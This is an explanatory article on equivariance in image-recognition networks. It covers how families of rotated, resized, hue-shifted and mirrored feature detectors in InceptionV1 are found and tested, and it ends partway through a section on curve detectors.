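# Equivariance in vision networks and its use in interpretability

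## Equivariance, features and circuits: what the terms mean

A function is equivariant if a change to its input produces a matching change in its output, by a rule that is the same for every input. For example, rotating a triangle moves its centre by the same rotation, so the centre is equivariant. The triangle's area is invariant because rotation does not change it.

Neural networks that recognise images are layered programs whose numerical settings come from training on labelled photographs. They have more equivariance than their designers built in, because training produces many internal detectors that are rotated, mirrored, resized or hue-shifted copies of one another. When the image rotates, activity moves from one rotated copy to the next. This interested interpretability researchers, who try to work out how trained networks compute their answers, because it could save them work. If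 ten detectors differ only in angle, researchers can study them as one.

### From an image to layers of responses

A photograph enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional network, long the standard design for images, passes these grids through a series of layers. Weiler's *Convolutional networks & translation equivariance* describes the basic operation as sliding a template across the picture. At each position, the layer multiplies the numbers in a small patch by the template's weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and turns any negative total into zero, a step called ReLU. Sliding one template over the whole picture produces one new grid, called a feature map, with high values where the picture resembles the template.

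A layer has many templates and so produces many feature maps, which engineers also call channels. The next layer treats these maps as the first layer treated the three colours, so each of its templates spans all of them. With 64 maps below and a patch of five by five, a single template has 64 × 25 = 1,600 weights. In symbols, write f_k(y) for the value of map k at position y, ψ_k for the template's weights on that map, and b for the bias. The response at position x is then

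ReLU( b + Σ_y Σ_k f_k(y) ψ_k(y − x) ).

The network learns the templates during training, so nobody has to write them by hand. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them after each batch of images until the last layer's outputs mostly match the labels.

In this literature, a *neuron* is one channel, which applies the same detector at every position of the image. This convention affects neuron counts, since a neuroscientist would count a separate cell for each position.

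Most of the work on learned families of detectors concerns one network, InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. In 2020 the online journal Distill began publishing a series of articles on reverse-engineering the network. The series describes InceptionV1 as having around 10,000 neurons, a large number but one that a group effort could manage, and cautions readers to treat the articles as early, exploratory research.

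### Features and circuits

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that opened the series, defines a *feature* as a single number computed from the input. In practice, a feature is a property of the image that the network represents with one neuron or with a direction, which is a weighted combination of several neurons in a layer. The essay's main example is the curve detector. In mixed3b, a fairly early layer, certain neurons respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most strongly to one orientation, and together they cover the full circle.

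Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in a later layer, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. When the essay appeared, researchers disagreed about whether neurons typically have a clear meaning, and the essay described its claims as speculative.

A *circuit* is a set of features, together with the weights that connect them, that carries out a recognisable computation. For example, a five-by-five grid of weights connects an early curve detector, tuned to small curves, to a later one tuned to larger curves of the same orientation. Olah and colleagues found strong positive weights along the shape of a curve in this grid, with zeros or small negative values around them. A positive weight raises the later neuron's response when the earlier neuron is active at that position, so the later detector responds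 when small pieces of curve line up end to end along a larger one. When the early detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative, so those pieces lower the later detector's response.

The explanation above of how the network detects curves came from reading its weights, 25 numbers at a time, which is why weights appeal to circuit analysts. Most interpretability research looks for a simple account of a whole network's behaviour, which is hard to prove wrong. A claim about a circuit is easier to test because it predicts what will happen when somebody edits the weights. For example, Olah's 2020 conference talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* reported that removing a single detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals that faced right.

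The same talk compares a network to a program whose variables have lost their names. Every line of code is visible, but a reader can't understand the lines without knowing what the variables stand for. Researchers therefore have to understand the neurons before the weights. Both steps are slow. At the time of the talk, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons quite well. The number of connections grows faster than the number of neurons. Ten detectors in one layer and ten in the next make a hundred pairs, and at 25 weights per pair, that is 2,500 weights for a small part of the network.

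### Groups, and what it means for a group to act

Symmetry can reduce that count, and the mathematics of symmetry starts with groups. A *group* is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone. More exactly, it meets four conditions: doing one member after another always gives a member of the set, one member is "do nothing", every member has an inverse in the set, and three members in a row give the same result whichever neighbouring pair is combined first. The rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group. A quarter turn followed by a half turn is a three-quarter turn, and one more quarter turn returns the image to its starting position. Shifts of an image by whole numbers of pixels also form a group if the image has no edges. Blurs do not, because a blur can't be undone by another blur.

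A *group action* specifies what each transformation in a group does to the members of a set. The "do nothing" transformation must leave every member unchanged, and acting with h and then with g must give the same result as acting with the combination gh. One group can act on many kinds of thing. For example, a quarter turn can act on a photograph by moving its pixels around the centre, or on a list of four numbers by moving each number one place along and the last number to the front.

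With these two notions the definition is short. Let x be an image, f the part of the network that turns an image into responses, and g a transformation from the group. The function f is *equivariant* if

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every g in the group and every image x. On the left, somebody transforms the picture and then runs the network. On the right, the network runs on the original picture and the transformation acts on the responses. Both routes have to end at the same place.

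The dot stands for an action on images on the left side of the equation and an action on responses on the right, and these can be quite different. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, use a separate symbol for each action and write f(ρ_x(g)x) = ρ_y(g)f(x). The function is *invariant* when ρ_y(g) is the identity for every g, so that transforming the image does not change the responses. Invariance is thus a special case of equivariance.

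### A worked case: shifting an image

Convolutional layers are equivariant to shifts by construction, and a single row of pixels is enough to show it. Take eight pixels with a bright bar two pixels wide:

0 0 1 1 0 0 0 0

Suppose a neuron is applied at each pixel in a row. It subtracts that pixel from its right-hand neighbour and replaces negative results with zero, counting anything beyond the right-hand edge as zero, so it responds to a step from dark to light. When the row is 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 0, a bright bar on a dark background, the responses are 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0. Moving the bar two pixels to the right gives 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 0, and the responses also move two places to the right, becoming 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0.

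Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, prove the general case with one substitution. Shifting the image by t replaces f(y) with f(y − t) in the sum given earlier. Renaming the summation variable turns the sum into Σ_y f(y)ψ(y − (x − t)), which is the original response at x − t. The proof requires only that the layer use the same weights everywhere. Weiler adds the converse, that any shift-equivariant linear map between feature maps must be a convolution. He also points out that the formula describes a shift of the whole image, but in practice an object can move against a still background, and only its part of the feature map will move.

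One exception occurs when the bar slides to the far left, so that the row reads 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0. The whole bar is still in view, but the dark pixel that should precede it lies outside the frame, so every response is zero.

Pooling causes a subtler failure. Many networks shrink their feature maps by keeping only the largest value in each small block. With blocks of two, the original responses 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 shrink to 1 0 0 0. If the bar moves one pixel to the right, the shrunken list becomes 0 1 0 0. If it moves one pixel further, the list is still 0 1 0 0. The first one-pixel shift changed the output and the second did not, so no fixed rule describes the effect of a one-pixel shift. Each two-pixel shift still moves the output by one place. Cohen and Welling attribute the loss of equivariance to skipping positions rather than taking maxima, and show that with a step of two the layer stays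 equivariant only to shifts by multiples of two.

### A worked case: turning a curve

Rotation is different, because nothing in a convolutional layer provides for it. A template for upward-bulging curves stays a template for upward-bulging curves however the picture turns. But suppose that training has produced four curve detectors a quarter turn apart, and name them up, right, down and left after the way the curve bulges. Over a patch that contains an upward-bulging curve, let them respond, in that order,

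(0.9, 0.2, 0, 0.2).

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is a reasonable one, with a strong response from the matching detector, weak ones from its two neighbours and none from its opposite. Turn the patch clockwise by a quarter turn about its centre. The curve now bulges to the right, and the responses are

(0.2, 0.9, 0.2, 0).

Every value has moved one place along, with the last moving to the front, which is called a cyclic shift. A second quarter turn gives (0, 0.2, 0.9, 0.2), and the fourth restores the original list. The four detectors together are equivariant, but no single detector is. The "up" response, for example, fell from 0.9 to 0.2 after the first turn, and 0.2 alone does not determine what the response will be after the next. Cohen and Welling likewise derive from the convolution formula that if an ordinary network learns rotated copies of a filter, the stack of feature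 maps is equivariant although the individual maps are not.

*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes ten such curve detectors in InceptionV1, so the group consists of ten rotations by multiples of 36 degrees, and the list of responses has ten entries. Olah and colleagues claim only that the definition holds approximately. Some of the error is unavoidable, because rotating a square image by 36 degrees requires interpolating between pixels, whereas a quarter turn only rearranges them. Rotating the whole image, rather than a patch about its own centre, moves each response to a new place in the map as well as to a new neuron.

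### What invariance throws away

The largest of the four detectors' responses is an invariant quantity, because it is 0.9 both before and after the turn. A later layer can use it to tell that a curve is present, but not which way the curve bulges. The four separate responses contain the direction, and a later layer can still take their maximum if it needs only the presence of a curve.

Keeping the direction of each curve lets a network tell a circle from a square whose sides bend inwards. Both shapes have a curve at the top, right, bottom and left, but the square's curves bulge the opposite way from the circle's. At the top, for example, the circle's curve bulges upwards and the square's bulges downwards. A neuron that received only "curve here" from the four places could not separate the two shapes. Cohen and Welling argue more generally that invariant features leave a network unable to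 check whether parts are in the right arrangement, and they tested this on randomly rotated handwritten digits. An ordinary convolutional network misread 5.03% of the digits. A network that used four rotated copies of each filter but merged their responses at every layer misread 3.21%, and one that kept the copies apart until the end misread 2.28%. The order of these results fits the argument, though they come from a single small dataset.

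### Swapping neurons and mixing them

The cyclic shift for a quarter turn g can also be written as a matrix ρ(g) with the rows (0 0 0 1), (1 0 0 0), (0 1 0 0) and (0 0 1 0). Multiplying the old list of responses by this matrix gives the new list. Each row and column contains a single 1, so the matrix reorders the responses without mixing them. This is the narrow form of equivariance, in which copies of a neuron swap places.

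In general, ρ(g) may be any matrix that acts on the layer's whole vector of activations, as long as the matrices combine in the same way as the transformations. Schlesinger and colleagues give a simple example that involves no swapping between filters. The Sobel-X filter, an edge detector, measures how brightness changes from left to right. Rotating the image by 180 degrees rotates the output map by 180 degrees and reverses the sign of every value. The filter is therefore equivariant to half turns, and ρ(g) is multiplication by −1. In other cases, each new response is a weighted sum of many old ones.

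A definition this broad could cover almost any representation. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) observe that if a representation keeps enough information to reconstruct the image, some map from old responses to new ones always exists, because one can reconstruct the image, transform it, and run the network again. They therefore ask that the map be simple, preferably linear, and that the same map work for every image.

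There may also be no rule that gives the network's response to a transformed input from its response to the original. *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (Sun, 2026) shows that this happens when the network responds identically to two inputs but differently to their transformed versions. In the paper's example, the network keeps only the first of an input's two coordinates. If the transformation swaps them, the new response is the coordinate that the network discarded, so it can't be worked out from the old response.

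The narrow form is far more useful for studying a network neuron by neuron, because it pairs each neuron with a specific other neuron. A matrix that blends hundreds of activations may describe a layer perfectly without making any neuron easier to understand. Olah and colleagues say that their transformed neurons are a special case, and that a network could be equivariant in many ways without having any. They also use "equivariance" more loosely than its mathematical definition allows, applying it to families with a missing member and to variations that don't correspond to a simple operation on an image, such as dog heads with short and long snouts.

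### One member and a rule

The subject's central claim, which comes from that December 2020 article, is that an analyst who understands one member of a family and knows the rule relating the members can infer the rest. For example, an analyst who knows what the "up" detector responds to, and that the other detectors are quarter turns of it, can predict what the "left" detector responds to without examining it. The claim also applies to the weights, which rotate along with the features they connect.

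Olah and colleagues compare this to taking apart a compiled computer program. Compilers often inline short functions, which means they copy the function's body into every place that uses it. A person reading the compiled code therefore meets the same instructions repeatedly, but once they recognise the repetition, they need to understand the function only once.

Convolution already simplifies analysis greatly in this way. The architecture applies each detector at every position, so analysts study one neuron per feature, while neuroscientists face tens of thousands of translated copies. Olah and colleagues count this among their biggest advantages over people who study biological vision. Reducing ten curve detectors to one template is a smaller simplification of the same kind, but analysts need evidence that the ten detectors share a template, whereas the architecture guarantees that the translated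 copies do. Olah and colleagues report at least some equivariance in every network trained on natural images that they had studied, though their examples come mainly from InceptionV1.

The inference is reliable only to the extent that the copies match. One member may have slightly different wiring, or respond to something the others do not, and an analyst who fills it in from the template will miss that. Olah and colleagues acknowledge this problem, as well as the more practical one that a network's families are not labelled and they had to look through many neurons to find them.

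## Finding families of transformed features

InceptionV1's families are not labeled, so an analyst has to find out what individual neurons respond to and then notice which ones detect the same feature except for a rotation, a flip, or a change of size or hue.

The layers are, in order, conv2d0, conv2d1, conv2d2, mixed3a, mixed3b, and then the mixed4 and mixed5 layers. Researchers call the first five early vision and identify a neuron by its layer and number. For example, 3b:379 is a curve detector in mixed3b.

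### Making an image that excites a neuron

Training holds the photographs fixed and adjusts the weights. *Feature visualization* holds the weights fixed and adjusts the picture, until the picture excites one chosen neuron as strongly as possible. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start from random noise. At each step a program works out, for every pixel, whether a slightly higher or lower value would raise the neuron's response, and then changes all the pixels a little in the helpful direction. If A(x) is the neuron's response to image x, added up over all positions, the simplest version of the step is

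x_new = x + η ∇A(x),

where ∇A(x) is the list of slopes, one for each pixel and colour, and η is a small step size. They took 2,560 steps for each picture, with a more elaborate updating rule.

Without further precautions, the result is mostly noise, because fine-grained patterns that never occur in photographs can excite a neuron strongly. The main remedy is to randomly shift the picture by up to 16 pixels, resize it by up to 5% and rotate it by up to 5 degrees before each step. A pattern then grows only if it still excites the neuron after these changes. The rotations are small enough to keep a family's members distinct, since ten evenly spaced curve detectors would be 36 degrees apart.

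Unlike photographs, a visualization separates what causes a neuron to respond from what merely accompanies the response. Olah used neuron 4b:409 as an example in his 2020 talk. The photographs that excited it showed dog heads, but a detector for snouts, or for a fur texture found only on heads, would have responded to the same photographs. The visualization contained a snout, eyes and fur in roughly the right arrangement, which fits a dog-head detector better.

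A single visualization can still mislead. The picture for neuron 143 in mixed4a shows two eyes and some downward curves, so it looks like the top of a dog's head. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated several pictures at once and added a penalty for similarity between them. For each picture, they measured how strongly each pair of channels in the layer was active together, summed over positions, and they compared these values between pictures. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, and one had upward curves. The pictures shared a fur texture, and one of the photographs that excited the neuron showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour. However, the penalty can force unrelated details such as eyes into a picture just to make it different.

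### Looking at photographs, including the weak ones

*Dataset examples* are photographs, or crops of photographs, that produce a known level of response in the neuron. They usually come from the training set. For neuron 136 in mixed3a, the strongest examples in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) include the latticework of a microphone and the tiny head feathers of a hummingbird, each sharp against a blurred background. They also include the text of a watermark, which doesn't mark the edge of an object. The neuron therefore responds to fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other, not to object edges as such.

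Photographs are useful for more than checking synthetic images. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) tested how well people could work out what a channel responds to from either kind of image, and found that photographs mostly helped them more, in both early and late layers.

Analysts often look only at the photographs with the highest responses, which is risky. Many of the images that most excite 3b:379 are clocks, so the top examples alone could suggest a clock detector. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) instead sampled images from the whole range of responses, including the negative totals that ReLU turns into zero. The strongest responses came from clear curves at the neuron's angle. Weak positive responses came from curves that were too flat or slightly off-angle, and totals near zero came mostly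 from straight lines or images without arcs. The most negative totals came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's angle. The neuron is active at only about 11% of positions, usually weakly, so clear curves are a small minority of the cases in which it fires.

The sampling can also hint at related neurons. If curves at the wrong angle produce strongly negative responses in a neuron, its response depends on angle, and other neurons may respond to curves at those angles. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) sampled systematically, dividing the range from zero to the highest observed response into ten equal intervals and drawing random examples from each.

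### Sorting neurons into families

The fullest hand-made catalogue of neurons began when Olah tried to spend at least a little time on every neuron in InceptionV1. His team sorted the 1,056 neurons in its early vision layers into groups, using visualizations, dataset examples and the weights to and from neighbouring layers.

The high-low frequency detectors are an example of how an analyst can find a family. The analyst sees one neuron's picture with fine texture on the left and a smooth area on the right, then others with the texture at the top or lower right. The same description fits them all, apart from the direction. The analyst collects every neuron in the layer that fits and sorts the pictures by the direction of the textured side. In mixed3a this gives fifteen neurons, which cover the full circle. If they were evenly spaced, they would be 24 degrees apart. Families that vary in size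 or hue can be sorted the same way, from small to large or around the colour wheel. Sorting makes gaps and near-duplicates much easier to see.

Researchers can use weights to do some of the ordering. For a variant of InceptionV1 with cleaner first-layer weights, Olah and colleagues sorted the first-layer filters by the main pattern of variation in their connections to the second layer. Many of the sorted filters differ only in rotation, size or hue.

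The groups vary a good deal in reliability. Olah's team suspected that some families were real but described many others as categories of convenience, and it spent only a few minutes on some neurons. Olah nonetheless estimated in his talk that the team understood about 80% of early vision. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) provides a partial check from outside the team. The study used the hand-made families in the first two layers to predict which properties should vary, such as the angle and stripe width of edge filters. It then applied independent component analysis, a statistical method that splits a mixture of signals into separate sources, and found every predicted property among 16 components. This supports the properties Olah's team used to order its families, but not where it placed any particular neuron.

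Sorting features by eye does not scale well, so researchers have since automated parts of it. Some match channels numerically. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) trains a small second network that clusters related features.

### Where families sit and how large they are

Dynamically Typed's *Distill: Early Vision in CNNs*, a newsletter summary of the team's work, reports that two groups account for 85% of the neurons in conv2d0. One group is *Gabor filters*, which respond to small patches of light and dark stripes at a particular angle and act as simple edge detectors. The other is colour-contrast detectors, which respond to one colour on one side and a different colour on the other. Two layers later, in conv2d2, line detectors make up about a quarter of the neurons. By mixed3b there are more than a dozen groups, so each has a smaller share. Dynamically Typed's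 *Distill: Branch Specialization* counts 30 curve-related neurons, which include the ten curve detectors in mixed3b and detectors for shapes built from curves.

All 30 neurons are in the branch with five-by-five templates, one of four parallel branches in each mixed layer that work separately before the network joins their outputs. Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, describe the same tendency in AlexNet, an earlier image classifier with two separate branches in its first two layers. Black-and-white Gabor filters formed in one branch and colour detectors in the other. An analyst who has found one member of a family therefore has reason to search that member's branch first, and then the others. When Gorton looked for features spread over several neurons of mixed3b, even the most concentrated one had only about 80% of its positive weight in the five-by-five branch.

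Depth also helps locate families. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports similar families in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. The detectors' angles differ slightly between networks, but each family covers the full circle.

### Rotation

The most common families in early vision consist of rotated copies of the same feature. Besides curve, line and high-low frequency detectors, mixed3b contains rotated families of detectors for object boundaries, divots (sharp curves that stick out) and places where fur parts.

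These families repeat after different angles. A curve has to turn through 360 degrees before it looks the same again, a line through 180, and a hatch texture, made of two sets of lines crossing at right angles, through 90. A circle looks the same after any turn. For a group of rotations, the number of distinct detectors to expect in a family is the number of rotations in the group divided by the number that leave the feature unchanged. Twelve rotations in steps of 30 degrees therefore give twelve curve detectors, six line detectors, three hatch detectors and one circle detector.

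| Feature | Layers where it occurs | Rotations that leave it unchanged | Distinct detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | conv2d2 to mixed4a | 1 (no turn) | 12 |
| Line | from conv2d2 | 2 (0° and 180°) | 6 |
| Hatch texture | conv2d1, conv2d2 | 4 (0°, 90°, 180°, 270°) | 3 |
| Circle | conv2d2 to mixed4a | 12 (all) | 1 |

An analyst who expected twelve line detectors and found six might think that half the family was missing, when in fact it was complete.

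Edge detectors show that the rotation after which a feature repeats depends on what the neuron is invariant to as well as on the feature's shape. Rotating a filter for an edge with dark on the left and light on the right by 180 degrees gives a filter for light on the left and dark on the right, which is the negative of the original. Gabor filters in conv2d0 nearly always come in such opposite pairs. In conv2d1, *complex Gabor* detectors combine both members of a pair and respond to the edge whichever side is dark. A family of complex Gabor detectors therefore repeats after 180 degrees, although the simple step filters that feed it repeat only after 360.

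### Size

Circle detectors range widely in size, from a single very small one in conv2d2 to larger ones in mixed3a, mixed3b and mixed4a. Curve detectors follow the same progression, and mixed4a contains four high-low frequency detectors that work at a larger scale than the fifteen in mixed3a.

Olah and colleagues observe that the members of a size family usually occupy different layers. This is at least partly because each neuron receives information from a limited patch of the image, and the patch grows from layer to layer. An early neuron's patch is too small to contain a large circle. An analyst therefore has to search across layers for a size family, whereas most members of a rotation family are in the same layer.

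Scaling also fits the definition of a group less well than rotation does. Scalings by any positive factor form a group, since halving undoes doubling. But a network has only a few circle detectors, and doubling the largest circle gives a circle that no detector matches. Rotation avoids this problem because a full turn comes back to the start.

### Hue

Many colour detectors come in versions for different hues. A colour *centre-surround* neuron responds to one hue in the middle of its patch and the opposite hue around it, such as green surrounded by purple. Rotating the patch doesn't change the neuron's response, so the members of this family differ only in hue. Olah and colleagues found such neurons as late as the seventh or eighth layer, well beyond early vision.

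The transformation here is a turn of the colour wheel, which shifts every pixel's hue by the same angle and leaves greys unchanged. As with rotation, a 360-degree turn restores the original image. The network's hue families are less regular than the wheel. Some neurons respond to a range of hues, such as everything from yellow to red. Mixed3a also has neurons that detect the absence of colour. Turning the colour wheel does not affect their responses, so they are invariant to hue and belong to no hue family.

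### Hue and rotation together

Colour-contrast detectors vary in both hue and orientation, and the two properties overlap. Let the label (h, θ) stand for a detector with hue h on the side that faces direction θ and the opposite hue, h + 180, on the other side. Take a detector with green on the left and purple on the right. Moving every hue halfway round the wheel puts purple on the left and green on the right, and so does turning the detector by half a turn. In symbols,

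(h + 180, θ) = (h, θ + 180).

Now suppose that a network had detectors for 12 hues and 12 orientations, both in steps of 30 degrees. There are 12 × 12 = 144 labels. Adding 180 to both parts of a label swaps the hues and then swaps them back, which gives

(h + 180, θ + 180) = (h, θ).

Every detector therefore has exactly two labels. For example, "green facing left" and "purple facing right" describe the same neuron, so the 144 labels refer to only 72 distinct detectors.

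To list each detector once, an analyst can use all 12 orientations but only 6 hues, from 0 to 150 degrees. Olah and colleagues lay out their chart this way, with one row per hue. One hue step past the last row leads back to the first row, shifted by half a turn in orientation. The group of 144 combined changes of hue and orientation includes a half turn of both, which leaves every detector unchanged. This halves the number of distinct detectors, as with lines.

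The halving applies only when the two hues are opposites. In conv2d0, *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* identified detectors for green against purple and orange against blue, but also for green against red and blue against red. Green and red are a third of the colour wheel apart, so rotating both by 180 degrees gives magenta and cyan, not the original pair with its sides swapped. A detector for colour against grey also has only one label, because rotating the hue never moves the colour to the grey side. For such a family, 12 hues and 12 orientations would give the full 144 detectors. An analyst has to look at what is on both sides before deciding how many members are missing.

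### Left-right pairs in the middle layers

Rotated families become less prominent in the middle layers, and pairs that differ by a horizontal flip become common. Olah and colleagues' examples are dog snouts that point left or right, S-shaped curves and their mirror images, and a human to the left or right of an animal. The group has only two members, the flip and "do nothing", so a complete family has two detectors.

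Early vision also has flipped pairs, but they are hard to notice because the rotated families already include them. For example, the mirror image of a curve that bulges left is a curve that bulges right, which is also a rotation of the first. The same holds for lines and high-low frequency detectors, since each of these shapes has a mirror line. An S-curve has no mirror line, so no rotation turns it into its mirror image, a backwards S. Rotation also can't replace the flip for a dog in profile, because half a turn makes a left-facing dog face right but leaves it upside down. Flipped pairs therefore occur in both early and middle layers, and the main change with depth is that the rotated versions disappear.

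Olah and colleagues report this change without giving a cause. The most likely explanation is the orientation of things in the training photographs. Edges and curves occur at every angle, even in a picture of a single upright dog. Whole dogs are nearly always upright, because of gravity and because people hold cameras level, but they face left about as often as right. A network therefore benefits much more from detecting dogs facing in both directions than from detecting upside-down dogs. Many training procedures also mirror photographs at random, which would encourage mirrored pairs of detectors regardless of what the photographs showed.

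Some findings fit this account. Cammarata and colleagues place the change from abstract shapes to particular objects at mixed4a, and objects, unlike arcs, have a usual way up. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a progression from animal parts in specific positions, in mixed4b, to general animal parts and then specific animals by mixed4e. Neither finding tests the cause. A direct test would train the same network on randomly rotated photographs and check whether detectors for rotated dog heads then appeared in the middle layers.

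### Families without a proper group

Olah and colleagues include other loose families besides dog heads with short and long snouts. Some features have one version for humans and another for dogs. In a network trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, the researchers also found neurons that differ by camera perspective.

Each of these fails a different part of the definition. Lengthening a snout is not an operation on images in general, because it has no meaning for a photograph of a bridge. Swapping humans and dogs twice restores the original labels, so the swap does generate a small group, but no rule for moving or recolouring pixels carries it out. Changes of camera position can be combined and undone in the real scene, but they bring surfaces into view that the first photograph did not contain, so the second photograph cannot be computed from the first.

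Families that vary by snout length are harder to test than families that vary by rotation. An analyst can rotate any photograph by 36 degrees and predict which curve detector should respond. To test snout length, the analyst has to find or generate pictures of dogs with different snout lengths, and these pictures will also differ in many other ways.

A rotated family can also fail if a member is missing. The ten curve detectors in mixed3b are unevenly spaced, with two large gaps on one side of the circle, so some rotations turn a curve to an angle that no single neuron covers well.

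### Neurons that only look related

Features with similar visualizations may still be different. The boundary detectors in mixed3b look like edge or curve detectors, but they combine several cues, including changes in colour and in fineness of texture. An analyst who grouped them with curve detectors would misunderstand both families. Mixed3b also has *double curve* detectors, which respond to curves at two quite different angles. A single visualization might show only one of these angles, which would make the neuron look like an ordinary curve detector.

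Naming neurons after objects can hide the relationship between transformed versions of a feature. Olah's team compared their groups with an automatic method that names neurons after the labelled objects they correlate with. The method labelled neuron 372 in mixed3b a cat detector, but on inspection the neuron appeared to detect whiskers pointing left. An analyst who accepted the label "cat" would have no reason to look for a matching neuron that detects whiskers pointing right.

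Neuron 406 in mixed4a resembles a detector for upward-facing curves, apart from some puzzling responses at two other angles. Based on dataset examples, Cammarata and colleagues instead interpret it as a detector for the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, and they think of it as detecting tilted circles in three dimensions. If it were a curve detector, it should have rotated copies at every angle. But cups and pans mostly stand upright, so a network has little use for a detector of sideways ones. An analyst who put this neuron in a curve family would look for those copies and might record their absence as a gap.

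## Testing whether a family is equivariant

Ten neurons whose visualizations look like rotated copies of one curve may still behave differently when a real curve turns. The definition of equivariance gives the analyst a prediction to check. For ten detectors spaced 36 degrees apart, a 36-degree turn of the image about the position under study should pass each response to the next detector. Let a_k(x) be the response of detector k to image x, and let R_θ x be the image after a rotation by θ. The prediction is

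a_(k+1)(R_36 x) = a_k(x)

for every image and every k, with detector 1 following detector 10.

The ten curve detectors in mixed3b are probably the most closely studied neurons in InceptionV1. Cammarata and colleagues tested them in 2020, splitting the statement "these neurons detect curves" into four claims: that curves themselves cause the response, rather than something that tends to accompany curves; that the neurons respond to many kinds of curve; that they have no important second function; and that together they cover all orientations.

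A rotation test mainly checks the last claim. Ten detectors for rotated wedges would pass it just as well as ten curve detectors, so an analyst also needs to test what the neurons detect.

### Rotating photographs

The simplest test starts with photographs that strongly excite one detector. The analyst rotates each photograph in small steps and records the responses of all ten detectors at every step. A *tuning curve* plots one neuron's response against one property of the stimulus, and a *joint tuning curve* plots the responses of the whole family on the same axes.

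Olah and colleagues report that as the photographs turn, the original detector gradually stops firing and the detector for the next orientation starts. Cammarata and colleagues found that each neuron's response forms a roughly bell-shaped bump around its preferred angle, the angle at which it responds most strongly. In an exactly equivariant family, the bumps would all have the same height and width. Replacing x with R_θ x in the equation above gives a_(k+1)(R_(θ+36) x) = a_k(R_θ x), so each detector's curve is its neighbour's curve moved 36 degrees along the axis.

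An advantage of this test is that lighting, texture and background stay the same while the angle changes. But the results are biased towards one detector, because the analyst chose photographs that activate it, and some of that activation comes from incidental details in them. That detector's bump will therefore tend to be taller than the others even if all ten detectors are perfect copies. Repeating the test with photographs chosen for each of the ten detectors in turn would expose the bias.

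Photographs also come without labels for the angle or radius of the curves in them, so they can't show how much either property matters.

### Drawing the curves

Neuroscientists had the same problem and drew their own stimuli. Pasupathy and Connor (2001) built 366 closed shapes from convex and concave pieces of boundary and showed them to cells in V4, an area of the visual cortex. Most cells responded best to shapes with a particular kind of boundary in a particular place, such as a concave curve on the right, and the rest of the shape often had little effect.

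Cammarata and colleagues based their approach on such experiments. They wrote a program that draws curves of any orientation and radius, and plotted a neuron's response to each combination as a heatmap. The drawings that activated neuron 3b:379 most had an orientation and curvature close to those in its visualization. Some produced responses 24 standard deviations above the neuron's average on photographs.

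That figure shows that a bare curve can activate the neuron very strongly, without a clock face or other object that usually contains curves. A response 24 standard deviations above average would be practically impossible under a bell-shaped distribution, but the neuron's positive responses roughly follow an exponential distribution, which has a much longer tail. Suppose that the neuron is silent at 89% of positions and that its other responses are exactly exponential with mean s. Counting the silent positions as zeros, the average is 0.11s and the standard deviation is about 0.46s. A response 24 standard deviations above average is then about 11s, and the neuron would reach it at roughly two positions in a million. This is rare, but the training photographs contain far more than a million positions. The figure also measures only how strongly one neuron responds, so it is not evidence that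 the ten neurons match.

The strong responses in the heatmap form a triangle because the neuron responds to a wider range of orientations when the curve is tighter. Cammarata and colleagues explain that a tight arc contains segments at many orientations, and a full circle contains every orientation, so some part of a tight curve matches the detector even when the whole curve is rotated away from the preferred orientation. Nearly straight curves contain few orientations and excite the neuron only within a narrow range.

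The neurons respond to curves with a wide range of radii. They also respond to straight edges, which are curves of infinite radius, but less strongly.

Drawings also make it easy to vary properties that should not matter. Cammarata and colleagues changed the colour of the curves and drew them as filled shapes as well as outlines, and the detectors still responded according to orientation. The invariance is not complete, since Olah and colleagues note that the detectors respond slightly more when the two sides of the curve have different colours, and also when short lines stick out at right angles to it, an effect that Cammarata and colleagues call combing. The family can still be equivariant if every member shows both effects. But a test that used only smooth curves would not reveal whether one member lacked the combing effect, because smooth curves have no perpendicular lines.

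The method works for other families if someone can draw a suitable stimulus. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* tested the fifteen high-low frequency detectors with images that had a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. The researchers rotated these images and also varied the ratio between the two frequencies, partly to check that the orientation result did not depend on an arbitrary choice of pattern. Each detector responded to only a limited range of orientations.

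### Angles as a rival explanation

The neurons' partial response to straight edges suggests that they might respond to any shape with a suitably oriented edge, not specifically to curves. Cammarata and colleagues couldn't test every possible shape, so they chose a demanding case, an angle made of two straight lines, which resembles a curve without the roundness.

They varied the angle's sharpness and orientation and plotted the responses as before. The heatmap contained two streaks instead of a filled triangle. In each streak, one of the angle's two lines runs along the tangent of the neuron's preferred curve. The streaks meet where the angle as a whole looks most like that curve, and the response is strongest there. The neuron also responded, more weakly, to angles that faced the wrong way.

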